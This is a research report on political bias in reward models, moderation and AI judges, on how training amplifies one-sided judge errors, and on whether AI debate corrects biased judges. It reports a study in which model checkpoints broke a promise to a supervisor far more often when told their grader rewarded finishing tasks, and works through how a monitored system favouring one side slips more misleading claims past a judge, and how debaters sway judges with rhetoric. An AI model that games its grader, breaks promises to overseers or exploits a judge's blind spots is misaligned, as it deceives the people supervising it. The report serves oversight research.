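This seems to conflict with the left lean in Fulay and colleagues' study, which also tested UltraRM, but the two studies measure different things. Elle's score depends on how well a model matches both the answer a group favours and how divided the group is. For example, suppose a reward model scores four ordered answers equally, which converts to 25% each. On Elle's scale, where 1 is a perfect match, it scores 0.93 for a group that splits 30, 30, 20 and 20, but only 0.60 for a group in which 85% choose the first answer. A model with no opinion would therefore score as closer to divided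 groups than to committed ones, which could partly explain why people with strong ideologies ranked low.

Elle also tried telling the reward models which group to answer for, but this had only small effects and didn't reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions. An operator therefore probably can't correct a reward model's lean by adding a line to the prompt. By contrast, the moderation models that Civelli and colleagues tested changed their verdicts considerably when given a partisan persona.

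### Newer reward models

Work from 2026 shows that reward models still have systematic faults, but it has mostly looked at non-political ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available. They found persistent biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and new ones related to answer order and the styles of particular models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces some biases of this kind to the training pairs. If the chosen answers have a surface feature slightly more often than the rejected ones, a reward model can learn to rely on that feature more than people do.

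A reward model that favors longer or more confident answers can look politically biased if one side's answers in a test are longer or more confident. Sycophancy could also hide a political lean. A reward model might prefer left-wing answers when the user sounds left-wing and right-wing answers when the user sounds right-wing. A test that uses statements without a user would miss this.

### Where the lean could come from

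A reward model is built from an ordinary LLM, so it may inherit preferences from that LLM's pretraining on huge amounts of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, in one word, and recorded how each model scored every possible one-word answer. Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement, while Gemma-based models tended to favour words about relationships. An earlier test compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based model gave its highest score to "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "Love".

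To check the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models from both families on the same data. The difference shrank early in training and then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, and models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after that many.

Each model family inherited a mixture of values associated with the left and the right. Psychologists associate care and fairness more with liberals, and authority, loyalty and sanctity more with conservatives. The Llama-based models ranked words about fairness and authority higher than the Gemma-based ones did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Fulay and colleagues had not identified the source of the bias. Christian and colleagues present pretraining as that source, but they tested single words, not political statements, so pretraining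 is still a hypothesis as the source of a left–right lean.

The content of the training data gives some support to the idea that the lean comes from the starting model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used LLMs to classify samples of documents from six training datasets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six. The ratio was 2.55 to 1 in the Pile, the text used to pretrain Pythia, so the Pythia models that Fulay and colleagues trained on truthfulness may already have leaned left before that training. Yet a larger Pythia model showed no significant stance on four of eight policy issues and slightly favoured restricting migration. Repeating the truthfulness training on several families of LLM would show how much of the lean comes from the starting model.

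In the preference data for OLMo 3, an open LLM, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was 4.46 to 1. Every preference pair contains both a chosen and a rejected answer, so this ratio doesn't show that left-leaning answers were preferred. The classifier that labelled the documents also made one-sided errors. On a test set of news articles, it missed 41% of the left-leaning ones and 25% of the right-leaning ones. This would make the ratios too low, unless it also mislabelled neutral documents as one side more often than the other.

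When AI supplies the preferences, they may not follow the written principles it was given. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, gave three LLMs Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and had them rank answers by its principles. The researchers then scored each answer on 89 behaviours and estimated how much weight the rankings gave to each behaviour. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but Gemma's rankings gave it positive weight. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. An unintended political preference could get into AI-written rankings in the same way.

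### Must an honest and harmless model lean left?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the lean results from AI companies training their models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and is not a defect. In practice, Hagendorff argues, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and unfairness, which are mainly concerns of the left. Honesty means following the evidence and expert consensus, and denial of climate change or vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right. Hagendorff concludes that a model trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias", and that people who want to remove this bias are in effect arguing against harmlessness and honesty.

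The point about honesty is correct for false claims, which a reward model should score low even if one side makes more of them. But it can't explain most of the results Hagendorff cites from Fulay and colleagues. If respect for scientific consensus produced the lean, the models trained on truthfulness should have leaned left most strongly on climate change, but their gap was more than three times as large on labour unions, where the dispute is largely about values. They also leaned right on the death penalty, and one of the 12 combinations didn't lean left overall. The models trained on human preferences fit the argument better because climate change was among their largest gaps, but so was animal rights, a mostly moral dispute.

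Hagendorff also holds that the lean appears to enter after pretraining, when companies train models to behave well. The evidence is mixed. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work in which models started further to the right and moved left during this later training. But in Ceron and colleagues' study, OLMo 3 already took the same side on most policy issues before the later training. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) also found that models without this training made mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though the skew was generally milder than in finished chatbots. An AI judge, GPT-4o mini, classified those recommendations, so its errors may have affected the result. On balance, the later training probably strengthens a lean that is often there already.

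The part about harmlessness depends on what counts as harm, which the two sides disagree about. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child thinks the pro-choice statement in the abortion pair defends a grave harm. An instruction to avoid harm favours the left on this question only if the developer or the raters have already adopted the left's view. Hagendorff acknowledges that conservative values such as loyalty, authority and sanctity are missing from the companies' guidelines. But the companies chose what to include, so a lean that results from their choices isn't inevitable.

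Gaebler and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct test. Their 89 behaviours included how fully an answer argues the liberal case and how fully it argues the conservative one. They raised the weight on one, lowered the weight on the other, and fine-tuned the three LLMs on the answers that scored highest under the new weights. Another AI judge then rated the political lean of the models' answers. Their lean varied about as widely as it does among existing chatbots, including on topics left out of the training. The models' willingness to help with harmful requests stayed fairly stable.

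A model can therefore become more conservative without becoming much more harmful, at least when harm means helping with harmful requests. Hagendorff could reply that the argument is also about prejudice and exclusion, which the test did not measure. The experiment also used one round of training on preselected answers, and stronger training might link conservatism and harmfulness more tightly.

When Gaebler and colleagues increased the weight on helpfulness, some models' answers became more liberal. The shift was most noticeable in Gemma when it had been pushed hard towards conservative positions. They had expected some overlap with politics, since judgements about harm are partly political. This fits a weaker version of Hagendorff's claim, in which the usual training goals tend to move models to the left but developers can counteract this.

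## What happens when a one-sided judge trains or supervises other models?

In scalable oversight, a weaker judge, human or AI, supervises a more capable AI system. The judge may supply the rewards that train the system, or check its work and flag what looks wrong. When the judge's errors favour one side, they do more damage than the same number of random errors, because training can amplify them and the system can learn to exploit them.

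### Random and one-sided errors in training data

Suppose one answer supports side A and another supports side B, and 60% of careful raters prefer B's. If a quarter of the raters start choosing at random, B's answer is still chosen 57.5% of the time. If that quarter always chooses A's answer instead, B's share falls to 45%, and a reward model trained on the choices will score A's answer higher. Collecting more ratings would make the reward model more likely to learn the right order if the errors are random, but the wrong order if they all favor A.

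Experiments confirm that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models scored 80.4% on a standard accuracy test when a quarter of their training labels were random and 75.7% when half were, while guessing would score about 50%. A systematic shift in the ratings also did little harm, but the study describes this as a calibration error. A shift that affects both sides' answers alike would leave their order intact, unlike the raters who always choose A. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues, based on research into other kinds of model, that a reward model will probably learn errors that run in a consistent direction.

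Random errors still do harm, but they lower a model's quality rather than push it towards one side. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a model won 74.3% of comparisons when its reward model was trained on clean preferences, and 48.7% when its reward model was trained on noisy ones.

### How training enlarges a small bonus

Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from where it started. Let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π₀(y) the starting model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

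Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) ÷ π₀(y)]

The second sum measures how far the model has moved, and β is the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this by setting the derivative for each answer to zero while keeping the probabilities' total at one. The result is

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y) ÷ β + constant

so each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β).

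Now suppose the reward model adds an undeserved bonus δ to every answer that supports side A. This multiplies the weight of each of those answers by exp(δ ÷ β) and leaves the weights of B's answers alone. The odds that the trained model supports A are therefore exp(δ ÷ β) times what they would have been without the bonus. If they would have been even, A's share of the answers becomes:

| Bonus | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
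|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 55% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 99% |

In the previous section's example, a pool of raters that was 60% left-wing produced a reward gap of 0.41 in the left's favour. With a β of 1, a model trained on that reward would give the left's answer 60% of the time, matching the share of left-wing raters. With a β of 0.1, it would do so 98% of the time.

The penalty can be much weaker than this. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a β of 0.001 as common. At that strength, a bonus of 0.005 would take side A from 50% to 99%. These numbers depend on the scale of the rewards, so combining one system's β with a left–right score gap measured on another system's reward model would not give a reliable estimate.

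The effect also depends on the starting model. If it would support A in 1% of answers without the bonus, a bonus of 0.5 raises that share to 2.7% when β is 0.5 and to 60% when β is 0.1. Strong training can therefore make a model often take a position that it rarely took before.

Even errors that average zero can favour a side if they are larger for that side's answers. Suppose the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on A's answers and 0.1 on B's. The average of exp(error ÷ β) is then exp(σ² ÷ 2β²), where σ is the standard deviation. With a β of 0.1, this comes to 7.4 for A and 1.6 for B, which raises A's share of answers from 50% to 82%. Training favours the answers that the reward model overrates most, and more of those support A. A reward model that understands A's arguments less well could therefore promote them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* makes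 the related point that a few answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the effect as training pressure increases.

All these percentages are calculated for the best possible solution to the training problem, which real training only approximates. The measured evidence is consistent with them but less direct. In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a model trained with a weak penalty settled almost entirely on the option with the highest reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* found that reward gaps in favour of agreeing with the user were common and changed models' behaviour in every configuration tested. The closest evidence on politics is an experiment by Gaebler and colleagues, in which changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments changed models' lean. None of these experiments tested whether a known left–right bonus produces the shift that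 the formula predicts.

A company can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. If each answer is equally likely to support A or B, and the bonus for A outweighs all other differences, the user sees an answer for B only when every generated answer supports B. With four answers, the user sees one for A 94% of the time.

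Some training methods have no separate judge and base the reward on the model's own answers. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) analyses a method that rewards every answer matching the model's most common one. This method reinforces a mistake more strongly the more consistently the model makes it. If 60% of a model's answers contain the same mistake and 30% are correct, the mistaken answers earn the reward and the correct ones don't, so 90% of the answers get the wrong reward.

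### Why more judges may not help

Suppose three moderation models each miss 30% of side A's violations and vote on every post. If their errors are independent, the majority misses a violation when two or three of them do:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

If they all miss the same violations, the majority still misses 30%. Now suppose each model misses 60% of side B's violations. Even with independent errors, the majority misses

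3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8%

Voting makes the more common verdict even more common, whether or not it is right. In this example, it widens the gap between the sides from 30 percentage points to 43. An operator who looked only at the average would see a slight improvement, with the share missed falling from 45% to 43%.

Real judges fall between independence and complete overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the share of cases that two judges both get wrong:

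both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the judges' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The measurements of ρ come from 15 open models judging whether claims were true. Their verdicts were read using probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. If two judges each miss 30% of violations, the formula predicts that both will miss the same violation 16.6% of the time when they come from the same family and 14.5% when they don't, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. The measured benefit of mixing families was similarly small. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. With a second kind of probe, mixing families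 gave no benefit.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine LLMs from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. A standard formula converts k judges with an average error correlation of φ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

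k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel. Human panels simulated from the same kind of data were equivalent to four to six independent votes. Asking the LLMs to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

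The panel's shared errors also leaned toward one answer. When all nine judges got an item wrong, a vote among them couldn't correct the error. About half of the confusions on these items came from wrongly answering "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of items.

Shared errors could become more of a problem as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On a leaderboard where each question had three wrong options, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least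 one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, fewer than the best single model (90.5%).

Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers by comparing them with their own. Graders tended to underrate models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever they had got the same question wrong. This matters for scalable oversight, where the judge is usually weaker than the model it supervises. A judge whose answers repeat one side's factual misconceptions would penalise a more accurate model for contradicting them.

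None of these studies compared political sides, so they don't show how often judges share a one-sided error. The closest evidence in this report is the 26 HateCheck items that four moderation models all got wrong.

### Reviewing only what the judge flags

Many systems send flagged items to people and let everything else pass. The moderation model in the first section read 1,000 posts from each side and made 100 errors on each. Suppose people now review every flag and never make a mistake:

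| Errors left | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 10 missed, 90 wrongly flagged | 55 missed, 45 wrongly flagged |
| After review | 10 missed | 55 missed |

The reviewers corrected 135 errors but read none of the missed violations. Accuracy rose from 90% on both sides to 99% on side A and 94.5% on side B. In the reviewers' records, A appears to break the rule twice as often as B, with 90 confirmed violations to 45, although each side committed 100. If the company retrained the model on these results and treated unflagged posts as harmless, it would teach the model that B's 55 missed violations were acceptable.

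The same arithmetic applies when a judge monitors another AI system. Here A and B are the sides that an answer can help, and the violations are misleading claims. A system that misled equally in both directions would get 32.5% of its misleading claims past this judge, while one that misled only in B's favour would get 55% past. If the judge instead missed 32.5% at random, favouring one side would not get more misleading claims past it.

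### Do models learn what a grader favours?

A model can exploit a judge's leaning only if it learns about it and acts on it. Researchers call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints came from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

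The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said the grader preferred one coding style and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The documents never showed a model following anyone's preference, so any difference between the two copies' code showed whose preference they followed. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preference. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less across checkpoints.

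The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, but the same thing happened with honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose whether to break the promise to finish the job. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 9% when they said that it rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint had already been breaking its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

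Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that a reward-seeking model that knew its grader favoured one side would write in that side's favour when it expected to be graded, though they did not test political leanings. The researchers supplied the model's beliefs, so the results don't show whether a model would discover such a leaning by itself. The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

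If models do behave this way, political bias will be harder to find. The bonus in the training formula would tilt a model's answers generally. A reward-seeking model might tilt them only when the context suggested that grader would score them, so an auditor would also have to test the model where nothing suggested grading.

### Random checks of what the judge passes

To find one-sided misses, a company has to check a random sample of the items its judge did not flag. In the 1,000-post example, 1.2% of A's unflagged posts and 6.0% of B's break the rule. By the sample-size formula in the section on audits, checking about 230 unflagged posts from each side would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one post in a hundred broke the rule, it would take about 2,500 from each side. Random checks should come before other safeguards, since a company can't correct a one-sided error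 until it knows which side's violations its judge is missing.

Reviewers find more errors if they start with the most suspicious items. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank claims that two models had both accepted, with the most suspicious first. Depending on the dataset, 31% to 48% of the claims in the top tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. The detector did much worse on datasets it hadn't been trained on. It might also overlook one side's errors, so a company would still need random checks.

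They also describe a check that needs no labels. A judge that accepts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them, so two judges that each accept both statements share an error. The check misses partisan judges. A judge that always believes one side's version of a disputed fact accepts that side's claim and rejects the opposite, so it never contradicts itself, even when it is wrong.

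### Different thresholds for each side

A company that knows its model misses more violations by side B could lower the threshold for B's posts. But in the first section's example, the model is also worse at telling B's violations from B's harmless posts (a d' of 1.52, against 2.56 for A), so a new threshold can match A's miss rate or A's wrong-flag rate, but not both. A's rates are 10% and 10%. The bell-curve model gives these options for B:

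| Threshold for side B | Violations missed | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 55% | 5% |
| Same wrong-flag rate as A | 41% | 10% |
| Equal error rates within B | 22% | 22% |
| Same miss rate as A | 10% | 41% |

With the last option, the model would wrongly flag about 365 of B's 900 harmless posts, compared with 90 of A's.

One objection to separate thresholds is that they treat the sides unequally. Mirrored pairs can show whether that is true in a particular case. If the model gives mirrored texts the same score, and misses more of B's violations only because they are subtler, the objection is strong, because a lower threshold for B will make the model flag B's version of some texts and pass A's. If the model gives B's version a lower score just because it comes from B, the objection is weak, because a lower threshold can cancel out the difference and give mirrored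 texts the same verdict.

Even in the second case, the model has to identify which side each post comes from, and writers could disguise their side to get the more lenient threshold. Separate thresholds are more practical when the sides differ in something visible, such as language. Otherwise, retraining the model on the violations it misses would be better.

### Mixed panels and referral to people

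Choosing models from different companies, the usual way to build a mixed panel, doesn't guarantee that their leanings differ. If one reward model gives A a bonus of 0.5 and another gives B the same bonus on the same scale, averaging their scores cancels the bonuses. But if three models from three companies all favour A, their average will favour A too. An operator therefore has to measure each judge's errors separately for each side before choosing the panel.

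Cleverer ways of combining verdicts have helped only a little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each judge's error pattern. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. *CARE* (2026) proposes a method that models the biases judges share. Kohli cites error reductions of up to 25% for this method but expects it to face the same limit.

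An operator can also refer items to people whenever the judges disagree. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items. Referring all of these would have exposed about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but people would have had to judge two thirds of the material. The other 29 errors were among the 319 unanimous verdicts, 9.1% of which were wrong. Disagreement between only two judges exposes a smaller share of errors, roughly 40% of the more accurate probe's errors in Gorbett and colleagues' tests.

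This kind of referral can also be one-sided. If the judges all tend to miss B's violations, they will agree that those posts are harmless, and human reviewers will rarely see them. The operator should therefore refer a random sample of unanimous verdicts to the reviewers too. On questions of value, the reviewers should also come from both sides.

### Reading a judge's internal activity

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for signs of unfair scoring inside the judge. To each answer they added cues that should not affect the score, such as a note about the author or about earlier reviewers' opinions. On a scale of 1 to 10, Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by an average of 1.56 points when a note said that most reviewers disliked the answer, and by 0.94 when a note linked the author to a negatively viewed group, for example by calling the author an extremist. The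 answer was identical in each case, so these changes were errors for a judge that was supposed to grade only the answer.

The researchers then found patterns in the model's internal activity that accompanied the biased scores. Adding one of these patterns while the model judged an ordinary answer reproduced the bias, and subtracting it from a biased case brought the score back towards normal. A simple detector based on these patterns could also predict when a cue would lower the score by at least a point. On three benchmarks it had not been trained on, the detector scored 0.82 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 for an LLM that read only the text.

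This could help an operator with access to the judge's internals choose verdicts for human review. But political side was not one of the cues, and the detector learns from examples that someone has already labeled unfair. Reading internal activity also doesn't make judges' errors independent. In Gorbett and colleagues' comparison, two models' probes both accepted the same false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the models' ordinary answers, but the rate fell only because the probes were more accurate. An operator who wanted to use such a detector on contested questions would have to train it on mirrored political pairs that both camps had approved, then check that it catches unfairly lowered scores equally often on each side.

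## Can AI debate correct a judge who starts with a strong belief?

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human or AI judge decides which answer is right. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Debate is a prominent proposal for scalable oversight because a judge who can't find the flaw in a capable system's argument may still recognise it when a rival points it out. But a judge with a strong prior belief might dismiss the flaw even then. In the main experiment on this problem, debate made people on both sides of a dispute more accurate, but the published results don't show whether it made their errors less one-sided.

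### What debate theory assumes about the judge

In the theory of debate, one system breaks a complicated claim into simpler ones and the other challenges them, until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for a person to settle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a dispute over a large change to a computer program that narrows to which version of a library the program uses. They prove that, under certain conditions, training on such debates rewards correct answers. The proof treats the final human verdict as the truth, and they leave systematic human errors to future work. According to Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgment as a black box that answers whatever it is asked.

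Both protocols require arguments that small errors can't overturn. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that counts as true if most published papers support it. If two thirds of the papers support it, misjudging a few doesn't change the result, but if only 50 out of 99 do, a single mistake can reverse it.

This requirement protects better against scattered errors than against one-sided ones. Suppose a claim is true, two thirds of the papers on it support it, and a judge reads them all. If the judge misjudges 30% of the papers on each side, 57% will still appear to support the claim. If the judge misjudges 30% of the supporting papers and none of the others, only 47% will appear to support it, and the claim will lose. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises the related objection that existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

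*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a partial remedy. Suppose people give wrong answers to at most a small share of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The debater attacking a claim could then overrule the judge on up to that share of questions, so the defender would need an argument that survives any such set of errors.

Irving points out that that share depends on which questions the judge gets. A judge who is wrong about 2% of ordinary questions could be wrong about most of the questions in a debate if the debaters steer towards those the judge gets wrong. If the errors favour one side, that side's debater has a reason to do so. A reader asked how anyone could measure the share when there are no known right answers. One suggestion in the discussion is to have larger and more expert teams answer some of the questions again. That could work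 for a question about a vaccine trial, but on a question of value the larger team would probably disagree in the same way.

Debate can't fix a process that human bias has already made unsafe. In a comment, Irving describes debate as a faster way of evaluating a large computation, and notes that systematic bias can make the full computation unsafe even without this shortcut. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling debate judges with signal detection theory, which could help show whether a judge demands more evidence from one side or can't follow that side's arguments.

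### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The study used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. For each claim, a participant judged whether it was true, discussed it for three rounds with two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and then judged it again. GPT-4o played all the AI roles and could cite both reliable and unreliable sources. The consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer, so it was wrong about half the time.

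There were 448 sessions of each kind. The figures below are accuracy, the share of claims that participants judged correctly.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's lead after the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

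Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The improvements of 15.2 and 4.7 points in the paper's summary are debate's leads over consultancy, shown in the last column. The sceptics' 4.7-point lead could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two leads.

Debate's lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. They ended up agreeing with the consultant in 78% of sessions, compared with 67% for sceptics, as calculated from the published counts. When a consultant argued against their correct answer, mainstream judges gave it up 61% of the time and sceptics 39%. The sceptics may simply have been less willing to trust an AI adviser, which helps when the adviser is often wrong.

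Two features of the experiment favoured debate. Participants did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 participants to judge the debates, partly for their thoughtful engagement. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. The consultant was also unusually unreliable. Participants were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, if the consultant had been right 75% of the time, they would have been right 72% of the time, slightly more often than with debate. But debate is meant for cases where nobody knows how much to trust the AI, so an unreliable consultant is still a useful comparison.

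Debate was better at protecting correct answers than at correcting confident wrong ones. Among participants whose first answer was wrong, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence, but only 33% of those who were at least 70% confident. Consultancy corrected 42% of the confident group, though the difference from debate may be due to chance. Among confident participants whose first answer was right, 13% abandoned it after a debate and 27% after a consultancy.

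### Accuracy can hide a lean

A directional test needs error rates for true and false claims separately, and for claims that help each camp. Rahman and colleagues balanced true and false claims across participants, but they report accuracy for neither split. Equal accuracy in the two groups could therefore hide opposite errors. Suppose each group made these errors after a debate:

| | Claims that favour the judge's camp | Claims that favour the other camp |
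|---|---|---|
| True claims wrongly rejected | 10% | 50% |
| False claims wrongly accepted | 50% | 10% |
| Accuracy, if half the claims are true | 70% | 70% |

Both groups would be 70% accurate, almost exactly as in the experiment, but they would readily believe their own side's false claims and reject half of the other side's true ones. Debate could have raised accuracy by 7 points without changing that pattern.

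It is also unclear how much the participants' beliefs affected their initial verdicts. Before the debates, the sceptics were only about two points less accurate than the mainstream group. Perhaps each group's errors on one kind of claim offset its errors on the other, or perhaps many of the claims had little to do with the dispute. One claim was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus, which supports neither side much.

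Sorting the existing claims by truth and by camp would be a useful first step, but the resulting error rates would be imprecise. Each group judged about 220 debates, so four equal categories would contain about 55 each. An error rate of 30% in one category would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The margin would be larger after accounting for each participant judging several claims.

### AI judges with borrowed beliefs

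Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge debates using personas based on the human participants' demographic details and stated beliefs about COVID-19. With a persona, GPT-4o was 78.5% accurate when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% accurate when they didn't. Without one, it was 69.8% accurate, about the same as the human judges.

The personas did not make GPT-4o's verdicts more like those of the people it was imitating, so its performance may not show that an AI judge can hold a partisan belief and still oversee a debate well. After debates, it agreed with the human participants 66% of the time with personas and 68% without. Two judges as accurate as the humans and the personas would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. The personas may have changed how carefully GPT-4o weighed the arguments without giving it the participants' biases.

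These accuracy figures also don't show which camp the errors helped, something that personas could reverse in the moderation experiment by Civelli and colleagues.

### When the judge's strong belief is that the AI is right

A judge can also start with a strong belief about the AI system itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested two simple ways of helping people who knew that an AI was usually right but sometimes wrong. The questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and few participants could answer them unaided. The AI's answers were correct 75% of the time.

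In the first experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 before answering. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, a kind of one-round debate. They were 73% accurate and the others 69%, a difference that could be chance, and neither group beat the AI alone. In an extended version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues (2025) report that people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Across all questions, these participants also moved less towards the AI's answer, and their stated probabilities were less accurate. The arguments may therefore have made people more reluctant to accept the AI's answer without making them much better at telling when it was wrong.

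In the second experiment, 106 people saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those who received the research questions were 73% accurate, compared with 74% for the others. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts reviewed the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

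Recchia and colleagues caution that these results are weak evidence about stronger methods, such as debates with several rounds. But an opponent in a debate supplies the contrary evidence that these participants failed to find, so the second experiment is a reason to test debate as well as a warning about human judges. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing such methods with an AI that argues for whichever answer it judges correct. As of 2026, they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model used this way.

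### Rhetoric that helps whichever side uses it

Debate works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can cancel that advantage. AI debaters accused two different suspects in a detective story, one of whom was guilty. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device: an early framing meant to anchor the judge, extra length, a logical fallacy or impressive-sounding jargon. Sometimes this was the side accusing the guilty suspect, and sometimes it was the other side. The facts of the story stayed the same.

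Each of 369 people judged one debate. The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half its debates would therefore win about 59%. The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if its device had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using it and had moved none away. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the average effect of such devices. But this selection also makes the result more relevant to training, because debaters rewarded for winning would also keep the tactics that work. The study can't show whether debaters would discover these tactics themselves, since the researchers told them what to do.

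The 8.6 points measure a shift in verdicts, not a difference in error rates between two camps. A judge who is swayed by jargon from anyone isn't one-sided, but the errors become one-sided if one camp's debater uses more jargon or if the judge sees through it only when one camp uses it. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel, but only one side used them in each of these debates.

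Recognising the device might help. After giving their verdicts, 30% of participants correctly identified the side that had used one. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people who had already rejected a side's case may have been more likely to call its arguments manipulative.

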